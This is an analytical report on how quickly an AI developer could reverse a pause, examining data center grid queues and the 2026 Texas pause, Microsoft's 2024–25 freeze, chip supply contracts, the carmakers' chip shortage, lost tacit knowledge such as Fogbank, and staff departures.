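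A power plant has to join a separate queue to connect to the grid. The median wait was 60 months in 2025, up from 20 months in 2005, according to Advanced Energy United's *Interconnection Progress Report* (2026). The wait may have peaked, since Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) found that timelines shortened in the first half of 2026.

Builders usually finish a large campus in parts. By September 2026, Oracle had received six of the eight buildings at its campus in Abilene, Texas, equivalent to 618 MW by Epoch AI's calculation. Before a large site in Texas can switch on, the grid operator, ERCOT, must check that the grid would remain stable. Projects in its August 2026 check expected power in the first quarter of 2027, five to eight months later. The developer also needs chips, which have their own supply constraints.

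These times can't simply be added together, because developers overlap the steps. A developer that orders transformers during the grid study may save more than a year, but it could lose more if it cancels.

### Delaying, mothballing, selling and cancelling

A developer that delays a site moves its dates back and keeps its contracts. If it mothballs the site, it stops building but keeps the land, the approvals and the right to power. If it sells the site, it recovers some or all of its money, and someone else can finish the work. If it cancels, it gives up everything it held for the site and pays whatever its contracts require.

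Early cancellation costs little by industry standards. A bill from the Texas Legislature sets a minimum grid study fee of $100,000. According to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), most Batch Zero projects also had to post security of $50,000 per MW by July 24, or $50 million for a 1 GW site. Under draft state rules, if a project withdrew, the utility would deduct its costs from the security and refund only 20% of the rest. If the utility had spent $10 million on the 1 GW site, the developer would get $8 million back and lose $42 million. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that developers and legislators have pushed for larger refunds, since Texas wants weak projects to leave the queue.

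The developer would lose more after signing the connection agreement. The proposed terms include a non-refundable fee of another $50,000 per MW and the full cost of the site's own lines and substations, according to Mondaq's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*.

The lost time is worth far more than the deposits. SemiAnalysis puts the possible revenue from inference at $100 million per MW per year. At that rate, a 1 GW site would earn $42 million in less than four hours. At a tenth of that rate, it would take about a day and a half.

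A developer that returns may also find that the local terms have changed. Ohio stopped offering its data center tax break to new applicants in 2026, after the cost rose from $554 million in 2024 to nearly $1.6 billion in 2025, according to CBS News' *Ohio suspends data center tax break as tech firms face pressure*. In September, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new data center applications. New applicants could not get the tax break or permit that existing projects already had.

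### Rules against speculators also penalise restraint

Requests for large connections in Texas total about 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record demand. Many are speculative or duplicates of other requests. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". A 2025 law therefore makes applicants prove that they control a site and disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas.

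Regulators can't easily distinguish a speculator from a developer that has stopped on purpose, because neither is building. Under the draft Texas rules, a project that misses its milestones has a six-month grace period before it forfeits security as if it had withdrawn. The utility would return the full remaining security only after the site had run at its contracted peak demand for five years, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. A developer that opened a data center and then left half its chips idle could fail to meet that condition.

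A proposed standard contract would let ERCOT give a customer's transmission capacity to someone else in certain circumstances. It would also base the customer's minimum bill on the peak demand in the contract, so the customer would still pay for an idle site. The commission's staff asked whether the contract should stop customers from transferring it, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. A ban on transfers could make it harder for a developer to sell a site together with its connection.

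These rules make sense for a crowded grid, where an unused place keeps out someone who would use it. Under them, a developer can probably mothball a Texas site for a few months without much risk, but can't count on doing so for years. A government that wanted developers to hold back could exempt them from the deadlines, though it would need a way to identify speculators who claimed to be holding back.

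### A 1 GW site stopped at three stages

For an unfinished site, the restoration time is how long the project takes to return to the stage it had reached. Under ERCOT's original timetable, for example, about 15 months separate the application deadline from the final transmission plan. Applications for the next batch should open in the summer of 2027, so a developer that gives up its place might wait up to a year to reapply. Restoration would therefore take 15 to 27 months, if later batches take as long as the first and open about a year apart.

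In the example, heavy electrical equipment takes 18 months. The other times are assumptions: two months to bring back builders, six months to install and test equipment and chips, and a week to restart a finished site. A developer that starts again finds land and orders equipment at once, applies for a grid connection at the next opportunity, and puts up the buildings while it waits.

| Stage when work stops | Developer keeps everything | Developer gives up the site and starts again |
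|---|---|---|
| Connection agreement signed, nothing ordered | A few days | 15–27 months |
| Buildings half finished, transformers about to arrive | 2 months | 18–27 months |
| Site running | 1 week | 24–33 months |

How quickly a stopped data center project can resume depends much more on what the developer keeps than on the stage at which it stops. A half-finished project with its contracts intact resumes sooner than an unbuilt one that has lost its place in the grid queue.

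The developer can also keep some things and drop others. If it keeps the half-built site and the grid connection but cancels the transformers to save money, it needs 18 months to get back to where it was, 16 months longer than if it had mothballed the whole project.

A careful developer might not order equipment until the grid study is complete. Restarting would then take 33 to 45 months at the second stage and 39 to 51 months at the third. The 39-month figure fits ERCOT's data reasonably well, since a project that applied in July 2026 would open in October 2029.

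A running site is quick to restart but the most expensive kind to stop. By SemiAnalysis's figure, a developer that leaves 1 GW idle gives up more than $8 billion in revenue a month, though it saves on electricity and other running costs. A developer that wants a cheap measure would rather stop an unbuilt site, but that gives up no compute until the site would have opened.

### Microsoft's freeze

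Microsoft tried nearly all of these options in 2024 and 2025, though for commercial reasons. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, doubted the company's demand forecasts and stopped several projects in late 2024, according to the newsletter ARPU's summary of a Bloomberg profile of her. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen thought Microsoft pulled back mainly because it didn't want to support more of OpenAI's training.

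Microsoft gave up the most capacity at the earliest stages. According to Bisnow, it let letters of intent for more than 1 GW expire, walked away from at least five parcels of land and ended leases of close to 200 MW. In March 2025, TD Cowen raised its count of abandoned projects to 2 GW. *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Barkin, 2025) reports that this total covers only non-binding letters of intent, but DCD's *Microsoft cancels up to 2GW of data center projects, says TD Cowen* (2025) reports that it includes cancelled and deferred leases. Microsoft kept binding leases for about 5 GW of capacity that was due to open between 2025 and 2028.

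Microsoft also froze construction of about 1.5 GW of its own data centers, which were due to open in 2025 and 2026. The sites had power and all their approvals, and some groundwork continued. But Microsoft stopped putting up buildings and delayed or cancelled orders for cooling and electrical equipment, so it gave up some of its production slots with suppliers.

Microsoft then ran short of computing capacity. In July 2025, Hood expected the shortage to last until the end of the year. By October, internal forecasts showed that restrictions on new Azure cloud customers in Northern Virginia and Texas would last through the first half of 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2025). In July 2026, demand still exceeded supply, although Microsoft had doubled its capacity in two years and added 1 GW in its latest quarter (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

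The abandoned leases can't have caused the shortage in 2025, because Patel and colleagues expected them to affect capacity only from 2027. The 1.5 GW of frozen construction might have caused part of it, since that was about four and a half months of growth at Microsoft's mid-2026 pace. But the company was also short of servers in some regions, and demand might have exceeded supply even without the freeze.

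Microsoft later reversed the decision and returned to the market. Between January and August 2026, it signed binding contracts for 10 GW, according to SemiAnalysis, five times the 2 GW in TD Cowen's count. Making up the lost time will take longer. Microsoft's earlier leases, signed largely in 2023 and 2024, had opening dates as late as 2028, and a similar wait would push some of the new capacity into the 2030s. The freeze was therefore fully reversible if measured only by signed contracts, but not for a developer that needed the computing in 2025.

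### When another developer takes the site

If a developer gives up a site and a rival takes it over, the developer loses capacity but the world's total compute does not change. This is a serious objection to unilateral cancellations, and the Microsoft case supports it. Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* reports that Google took over some of the capacity Microsoft had dropped abroad and that Meta took over some in the United States, though DCD places Meta's share in Europe. TechRadar's *Microsoft skirts around rumors that it has cancelled several data center projects* reports that OpenAI took up an option on computing from the cloud company CoreWeave that Microsoft had declined.

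Rivals had good reason to want the space. Microsoft had signed more than 60% of new leases for ready-to-use data centers between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2024, and had reserved still more through letters of intent. Meta alone contracted more than 5 GW in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026), so 2 GW of data center space would not have stayed empty for long.

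No other company could take over the 1.5 GW that Microsoft froze on its own land. Mothballing therefore probably reduced the industry's total capacity more, for a while, than abandoning leases did, and it was easier to reverse. Both are reasons for a developer that wants to slow the whole industry to mothball its sites instead of releasing them. Other companies can still offset some of the effect by buying the cooling and electrical equipment that the developer no longer orders.

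National figures are too uncertain to show how much data center capacity is lost. The research company Sightline Climate estimated that only about 5 GW of the roughly 12 GW expected to open in the United States in 2026 was under construction. SemiAnalysis replied in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter* that the two largest cloud companies were building more than that by themselves. With estimates this far apart, outsiders would struggle to notice the loss of a single 1 GW site.

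The objection is also weaker when the replacement tenant arrives late. The new tenant may need a different design or a new power agreement, which could delay the site's opening by months. That delay has some value if the aim is to gain time for safety research, though it doesn't benefit the developer that gave up the site.

### The Texas pause

A government can solve the problem of rivals by stopping everyone in its territory at once. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection to the Texas grid. He was concerned about electricity, water and local communities, not the dangers of frontier AI. ERCOT paused the Batch Zero study the same day and stopped approving power for data centers of 75 MW or more. On September 21, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for them.

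The grid pause stopped 17 large projects, most of them data centers, that needed only ERCOT's final approval. Their demand would eventually reach about 6.6 GW. The projects still had their sites and equipment, so they could probably start within days of getting that approval.

Projects further back could have been delayed for longer than the pause itself. ERCOT runs its stability check only four times a year, and a project can't enter until ERCOT has classified it. Six projects totalling almost 2 GW would have missed the August check because the audit had delayed their classification, so ERCOT asked the commission to let them take part provisionally. Small administrative choices like this can determine whether a pause of several months also makes a project miss its next chance to connect.

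In August, Chad Seely, a senior ERCOT official, said that the group study would miss its April 2027 date, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026). The original timetable left 245 days between classification and the results. If ERCOT started that period on December 17, when the commission meets to discuss the audit, the results would arrive around August 19, 2027.

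Many more projects dropped out for now because they failed the eligibility rules. In September, ERCOT provisionally placed 204 projects (66.4 GW) in its top category and 158 (127.9 GW) in a second one, which still need a study, and excluded 373 (302.2 GW). An excluded project has to wait for a later study, and even an accepted one can lose its place if it fails the audit, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). Much of the queue was speculative, so the loss of future computing is surely far smaller than 302 GW.

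Developers could also avoid the pause by keeping connections below 75 MW, building their own power plants, or choosing sites in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's grid. Kern finds that most projects under construction have a customer and their own power. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings in Abilene came online around November 1, three months into the grid pause, though Oracle hasn't confirmed this.

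The permit halt was harder to avoid but lasted only 56 days. The agency learned on Friday, November 13, that ERCOT had finished collecting information about local effects, and it was issuing permits again by Monday. The first apparently went to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project. During the halt, environmental groups found that some construction permits were still getting through. In response, the agency suspended those permits and switched from electronic to paper applications, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

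At the end of November there was no public sign that the grid pause was over. ERCOT planned to finish its audit by December 10, more than four months after the order. Outsiders may never learn which projects were canceled because of the pause. ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their answers, and by December 3 only six had indicated they were willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

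Abbott lost re-election on November 3. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office on January 19 and has promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass stricter laws. A developer that planned to wait for the audit may now have to wait for the legislature too. If it has reserved builders and equipment for early 2027, it must decide whether to pay to keep those reservations or give them up before it knows when ERCOT will let it connect.

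## Forgone chip orders

A developer that gives up a data center may also lose its place in the queue for chips. Chipmakers don't want to produce chips that end up in storage, so they watch their customers' building sites. C.C. Wei, who heads Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), told investors in July 2026 that his company checks the buildings, locations and server racks of AI data centers (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

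Frontier developers rarely deal with TSMC directly. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, orders the chips from TSMC and sells the finished product to cloud companies and developers. A developer that rents its computing has no chip order to cancel. It can only decline to rent more, and the cloud company can then look for another customer.

### Where the supply is tight

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. It prints circuits on thin discs of silicon, called wafers, and cuts them into individual processors. Labels such as "3-nanometer" and "2-nanometer" identify generations of this technology, not the exact size of every feature, as Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* explains.

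An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked so that data can move quickly. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate memory production. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC or another company mounts the processor and the memory stacks close together on a layer of very fine wiring, then fixes the assembly to a substrate, the base that connects it to the rest of the server.

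Wafers, packaging and memory were all scarce in 2026. Wei called the gap between demand and supply "very big" and said that packaging was scarce enough to limit his customers' growth. He welcomed a rival packaging technology because TSMC could sell more wafers if another company packaged them. In October, demand for AI chips was still far above supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026).

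SK Hynix said in 2025 that its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had been sold out since 2023 (The Asia Business Daily, *SK Hynix*, 2025). By that October, it had also sold virtually all its other memory output through 2026 (The Korea Times, *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand*, 2025). Nvidia expects memory to remain a bottleneck until January 2028, when its fiscal year 2028 ends (CIO Dive). SK Hynix has forecast three more years of supply constraints (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix forecasts prolonged chip supercycle with supply constraints*).

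TSMC also reported shortages of testing machines and of data-center power-management chips, which it makes with much older technology. Building an AI server requires all of these, so a supplier that frees up one doesn't necessarily allow more servers to be built.

New factories will help, but slowly. TSMC expects its 2-nanometer capacity to more than double in 2027 and its second Arizona factory to start production in the third quarter of that year, according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3-nanometer factory in Taiwan for the first half of 2028, a wait of some 15 to 20 months even though the technology already exists. Wei says developing a new generation of chip technology and bringing it to high volume takes more than five years.

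### How suppliers promise capacity

To get a place in line, a buyer first forecasts what it will need. These forecasts tend to be too high. Wei joked that although each customer tells him the truth, "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore makes its own estimate before it builds anything.

A purchase order fixes a quantity and usually a price. In November, Nvidia said it was absorbing higher component costs to honour existing orders and would introduce new prices in the fiscal year starting in February 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). A buyer that cancels and later reorders could lose its old price as well as its place in the queue.

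Memory makers now ask customers for much firmer commitments. SK Hynix has signed five-year contracts that require customers to buy set volumes and pay deposits (Money Today, 2026). Micron has signed 16 multi-year agreements with customers that include four very large cloud companies (Fortune, 2026). An analyst quoted by The Korea Times (2026) says orders now come first and capacity follows. SK Hynix can't accept every customer that wants such a contract (The Investor, *Chipmaker smashes Q1 records, upbeat on memory upcycle outlook*), so a buyer that drops one may not get another.

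These contracts make a buyer's place in the queue more secure but reduce the buyer's freedom to hold back. A developer or cloud company that has promised to buy memory until 2031 must pay for it, or negotiate a way out, even if it learns in 2028 that the next generation of AI is dangerous.

Nvidia's purchase commitments to its suppliers grew from $95.2 billion in January 2026 (Nvidia, *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*) to $390 billion in October, mostly because of multi-year memory deals. The portion for fiscal 2028 rose from $87 billion in July (Nvidia, *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary*, 2026) to $203 billion in October.

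That is about enough to supply everything Nvidia expects to sell next fiscal year. Its revenue should come to about $424 billion this fiscal year, and it forecasts 75% growth for the next, which would bring revenue to about $741 billion. At the gross margin it expects, 72% to 73%, those goods would cost $200 billion to $208 billion to produce. The match is partly luck, since Nvidia may pay for a part in one year and sell it in the next. But the match suggests that Nvidia will have most of those chips made whether or not any particular customer wants them.

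### What happens to a cancelled order

If one buyer cancels during a shortage, Nvidia can offer the chips to the next customer, so a rival may take over what the buyer gave up, as with an abandoned data center site. Many of the chips already exist in some form. In July, Nvidia held $31.6 billion of inventory, including parts and unfinished products, according to Nvidia (2026). That was about 17 weeks' worth at that quarter's cost of sales.

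A buyer that wants to order chips again can't check its place in line, because there is no public queue. It might get chips sooner if Nvidia finds extra supply, another customer drops out, or Nvidia favours it over a smaller customer. Otherwise, it may have to wait for new capacity. The wait could plausibly last anywhere from one quarter to well over a year, but nobody outside the suppliers can estimate it with much confidence. In terms of the five questions, restarting requires the consent of a supplier that has since promised its output to others.

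The result would be different if many large buyers withdrew together. Chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if AI developers slowed down, an analyst says in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Nvidia warns of excess inventory and purchase obligations if demand falls short of forecasts, according to Hudson Labs (2026). This happened on a smaller scale in 2025, when a US licensing rule cut demand for the H20, a chip Nvidia sold in China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and for parts it had promised to buy.

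Suppliers would then invest less. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, but Wei told analysts that the schedule for its latest $100 billion of investment in Arizona depends on the market. If the whole industry cut its orders for a year, TSMC could postpone factories that would otherwise open in 2028 or later. Developers would keep their relative positions, but they would all find fewer chips on sale when they resumed buying. A joint cutback is therefore more effective than a single cancelled order, and the industry would take longer to reverse it.

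### Returning to a newer chip

A buyer that returns after a year would probably buy a newer generation of chip. Nvidia's latest platform, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. Large cloud companies got it running in about a month, half the time its predecessor took. A customer that skipped the predecessor and bought Vera Rubin would restart with better chips, which would make up for part of the delay.

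Suppose a buyer spends the same sum d months later than planned, and the newer chips do g more work per dollar, where g = 0.4 means 40% more. The original chips would have produced one unit of computing a month from month 0. The newer ones produce 1 + g units a month from month d. The two totals are equal at month t, when t = (1 + g)(t − d), so

t = d × (1 + g) / g

If a buyer delays its chip orders by 12 months and the newer chips do 40% more work per dollar, it catches up with its original plan after 42 months. If the newer chips did twice as much work per dollar, it would catch up after 24 months.

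A price rise could remove most of this benefit. If Nvidia charged 20% more for the same 40% improvement in performance, performance per dollar would rise by only about 17%, and catching up would take 84 months. The original chips might have worn out or become uneconomic by then. But chips can stay useful for a long time. According to VectorShift, Nvidia said in November 2025 that customers were fully using its installed chips, including the Ampere generation, which dates from 2020.

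The newer generation of chips is worth more to a developer limited by electricity rather than money. If the new chips do more work per watt, a site with a fixed grid connection can do more computing than the buyer originally planned.

The catch-up time also gives a unit of computing in month 40 the same weight as one in month 4. That might be acceptable to a company that sells computing to ordinary businesses, but probably not to a frontier developer that needs the chips for its next training run, because its rivals could release several models before the totals meet.

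### The carmakers' cancelled orders

Carmakers gave up chip capacity in 2020 and found out how long it can take to get it back. They shut factories in Europe and North America in March as the pandemic spread. They and their parts suppliers expected a long slump, so they cut chip orders. Makers of laptops, game consoles and network equipment took up much of that capacity.

US car factories reopened in May, and sales recovered faster than the industry had expected, but chip orders lagged. TSMC said its automotive customers were still reducing their demand in the third quarter of 2020, and that demand suddenly recovered only in the fourth. In December, Volkswagen warned it would have to cut production. Ford closed its Louisville plant for a week in January 2021, and most other large carmakers soon cut production too.

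Foundries couldn't end the shortage quickly even after they gave car chips priority. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said a chip took seven to eight months to pass through the industry's supply chain. The shortage worsened when a winter storm in February stopped chip factories in Texas, a fire in March damaged a Japanese factory belonging to Renesas, a major supplier of car chips, and Covid-19 outbreaks closed packaging plants in Malaysia that summer.

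In September 2021, the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the chip shortage would reduce that year's vehicle production by 7.7 million and carmakers' revenue by $210 billion. The 7.7 million vehicles equal about a tenth of the roughly 80 million the world produced that year. S&P Global Mobility, a research firm, later estimated that the shortage reduced production by more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021 and about 3 million more in 2022.

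Chip supply recovered gradually. TSMC planned to make 60% more microcontrollers, the small chips that run functions such as brakes and windows, in 2021 than in 2020. Some carmakers sold vehicles without heated seats or other features that needed scarce chips. Demand for phones and personal computers weakened in 2022, which freed capacity, and by the first half of 2023 the losses had fallen to about half a million vehicles. Carmakers had reduced their orders for perhaps two or three quarters and then lost production for more than two years, though some of that loss came from the accidents and the electronics boom rather than the cancellations.

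Toyota did better for a while because, after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, it had made its suppliers keep two to six months of chips in stock. The stock protected Toyota only against a short interruption, and it still had to cut its planned production for September 2021 by 40%. Other companies also seem to have learned to secure supply early, since nine of the customers that signed Micron's multi-year agreements are automotive suppliers.

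An AI developer that gives up chip orders would, like the carmakers, lose manufacturing capacity to other buyers, but the damage would be smaller. A car needs all its chips, so one missing part worth a few dollars can delay a vehicle worth tens of thousands. A developer that receives 10% fewer AI chips can still use the other 90%. Carmakers also needed the same old chip designs because they had built and tested their vehicles around them, while an AI developer would usually prefer newer chips.

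Large AI buyers also have far more bargaining power than carmakers. Automotive chips brought in 4% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 66% for high-performance computing, the category that includes AI. But the carmakers' shortage eased when phone and computer makers cut back. An AI buyer that resumed ordering would compete mainly with other AI buyers, who may all want more chips at the same time.

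### Holding back without losing the place

A chip buyer that wants restraint has several alternatives to cancelling its orders. The buyer bears most of the cost of each, but the alternatives differ in what the buyer keeps and how much they reduce computing worldwide.

| Option | What the buyer keeps | Who bears most of the cost | Effect on computing worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer delivery | A place, if the new date is binding | The buyer, through lost use; the supplier too if demand is weak | Very little in a shortage |
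| Resell the chips | The money, minus any loss in value | The buyer, which must find new chips later | Almost none |
| Lease the chips out | Ownership | The buyer, if rent doesn't cover its costs | Almost none, unless the lease limits their use |
| Take delivery and leave the chips idle | The chips and immediate access to them | The buyer | A real reduction |

Deferral is probably the cheapest of these while chips are scarce. Nvidia can sell the chips to someone else today and supply the original buyer later, so it has little reason to refuse. The buyer should insist on a firm new delivery date and price, and preferably the right to switch to the newer generation. If the supplier promises only to try to deliver, the buyer is not much better off than if it had cancelled. In a slump, the supplier would be stuck with the stock and would probably want to be paid for waiting.

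Reselling chips recovers cash quickly in a shortage, and the heavy use of older chips suggests that they would find buyers. But a seller that later wants chips again has to place a new order at the back of the queue. The seller also can't easily stop the resold chips from ending up with a less cautious developer.

Leasing out the chips avoids the queue, and restoration takes as long as the lease has left to run when the owner wants them back. A three-month lease suits a short pause, but a tenant that has to move its own work onto the chips may demand a year or more, or a lower rent for a shorter term. The rent could still cover most of the cost of owning the chips.

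A chip owner can lease chips on the condition that the tenant use them only for inference. This limits training less than it appears to, because the tenant can serve its customers on the rented chips and use its own chips for training. To prevent that, the restriction would have to cover all of the tenant's computing, which few tenants would accept.

Leaving the chips idle lets the buyer resume fastest, and restrictions on chips that a developer already owns can bring most of the same benefit. But a buyer that spends $1 billion on chips with a useful life of five years loses $100 million if they sit unused for six months, before counting the revenue they could have earned. The supplier has already been paid in full, so the buyer bears the whole cost unless a government or other developers agree to pay part of it.

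## Staff who leave and customers who switch

A developer that leaves its chips idle still owns them when it wants to resume, but its researchers and customers may have accepted a better offer from a rival in the meantime. The developer can get them back only if they choose to return.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

When experienced staff leave, a developer can lose knowledge that exists only in their practice. Sociologists call this tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that building nuclear weapons depends on it. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. Most people can ride a bicycle,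 for example, but few could explain how they do it.

*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by the same two authors, summarises their evidence. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave their work top priority, but they needed four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. They spent part of that time producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so missing tacit knowledge doesn't explain the whole delay. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. Rehiring a few members of a team may therefore not restore what the whole team could do.

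MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if nuclear weapons designers retired without training successors, a country that wanted the bomb again would have to do something closer to reinventing it than copying it, though someone willing to take short cuts could still build a crude device fairly quickly. They think a test ban could cause some of the same loss of skill even without complete disarmament. An AI developer that kept all its researchers but did no large training runs for years might similarly lose some of its skill at them.

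Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the ways to make disarmament harder to reverse. An AI developer that pauses training but plans to resume wants to avoid that erosion. It has some advantages over a weapons laboratory, because a training run leaves behind code, logs and saved versions of the model, and few people lose their skills in a few months. But while retired weapons designers usually don't take their skills elsewhere, an AI researcher who leaves may go straight to a rival and use the skill of diagnosing failing runs there.

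### Remaking Fogbank

The United States had to recover a lost manufacturing skill in the 2000s. Fogbank is a secret material in several American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more when it began to refurbish the W76 in 2000. By then it had few records of the process, almost all the experienced staff had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

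NNSA recognised the risk and made a sensible plan. It would open a new plant by March 2005, which left two years to relearn the process. It would practise in the pilot plant in the meantime and consider a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, and NNSA moved money from the pilot plant to other programmes. It dropped the substitute partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, although an internal review of an earlier programme had warned against assuming "we did it before so we can do it again".

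In March 2007, NNSA found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep NNSA's warhead assembly plant on standby while others worked on the problems. The standby cost, more than a third of the total, included maintaining the technicians' skills.

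Engineers eventually traced the trouble to an impurity that the original process had left in the material. A later step depended on it, but nobody had documented this. The new team purified its ingredients more thoroughly and got a worse product. Once the engineers understood the impurity's role, they added it on purpose. The old staff apparently didn't know that the impurity mattered, so they might not have been able to explain the problem either. A developer can interview its engineers before they leave, but it can record only what they know, and its training runs may also work for reasons that nobody has noticed.

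GAO puts most of the blame on management, observing that the one-year delay in the programme almost exactly matches the one-year delay in opening the plant. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the report shows terrible mismanagement, not a shortage of technical expertise. This seems too strong, because GAO also describes the lost knowledge as one reason the work was so risky. But NNSA did recover the skill, and had been making Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008. In August 2009, in answers that the Center reproduced, NNSA said that Fogbank was not then delaying deliveries to the Navy.

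NNSA lost a year and $69 million that it had not planned for, in a programme estimated to cost about $3 billion. It could absorb the delay because the Navy had no other supplier. A frontier developer that needed an extra year to relearn its methods would find several better models on the market.

### Who leaves when a developer stops

AI researchers can change employers easily. California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce contracts that forbid staff from joining a competitor. Pay also gives them reason to move. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta, which was rebuilding its AI group, had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was trying to keep those people, so his figure is not a neutral estimate. Still, competition for senior researchers was clearly fierce.

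A pause would make it easier for rivals to recruit a company's researchers. Researchers often choose an employer for the chips they can use and the chance to release their work, and a halt to training takes away both. Much of their pay comes in shares, which may be worth less if the company falls behind. A rival that keeps training throughout the pause can also offer them work they can start at once.

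Staff can also pressure a company as a group. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned within days. The dispute wasn't about a pause, and the employees had shares and colleagues to protect, not only opinions about AI. Still, a board that ordered a long halt against the wishes of its staff would risk having them leave together and continue the work elsewhere.

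Caution can also attract people. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic. In 2025, SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. That ratio suggests that a reputation for caution doesn't drive engineers away, but it doesn't show that caution attracted them, because Anthropic was also growing fast and had popular coding models.

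The pauses of 2026 are a weak test of whether staff would leave a company that pauses, because OpenAI's lasted only days or weeks and Anthropic gave many of its affected staff other work. Support for the employees' open letter doesn't settle the question either, because a researcher who wants companies to slow down together might still leave one that slows down alone.

Some staff would leave without a pause, so only the additional departures count as its effect. In an invented example, a team of 100 normally loses 2% of its remaining staff each month, or 11 people over six months. If a pause raises the monthly rate to 5%, the team loses 26 people, 15 more than it would have otherwise. A pause could also lower the rate by keeping people who would have resigned over safety.

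Even if as many people join as leave, the mix of staff changes. The people most eager to build move to faster companies, leaving the developer with a more cautious staff. It may then do better safety research during the pause but find its staff reluctant to resume. Its least cautious rival may also speed up by hiring the people who left. This matters even to someone who cares only about safety, because a unilateral pause could move skilled people to the companies they worry about most.

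### Nvidia's attempt to return to China

A supplier can fail to win back customers even when it has permission to sell to them again. Since 2022, the US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to hold back China's AI development. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said his company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press report. Huang was campaigning against the controls, so he had a reason to stress how much Nvidia had lost.

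The US government has since relaxed its restrictions twice.

| Date | What changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Washington required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip designed for China | Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge |
| Summer 2025 | Washington agreed to license the H20 again | Sales came to about $50 million in the August–October quarter |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Washington allowed sales of the stronger H200 to approved customers | The first chips reached China only in August 2026 |
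| August to October 2026 | Beijing let in limited numbers | Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stopped shipping them | Nvidia forecast no data-center computing revenue from China |

The first attempt failed almost completely. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter when the licence rule took effect. VectorShift puts quarterly sales after the rule was relaxed at about 1% of that. Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the chip, which the company denied, and had discouraged local firms from buying it. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

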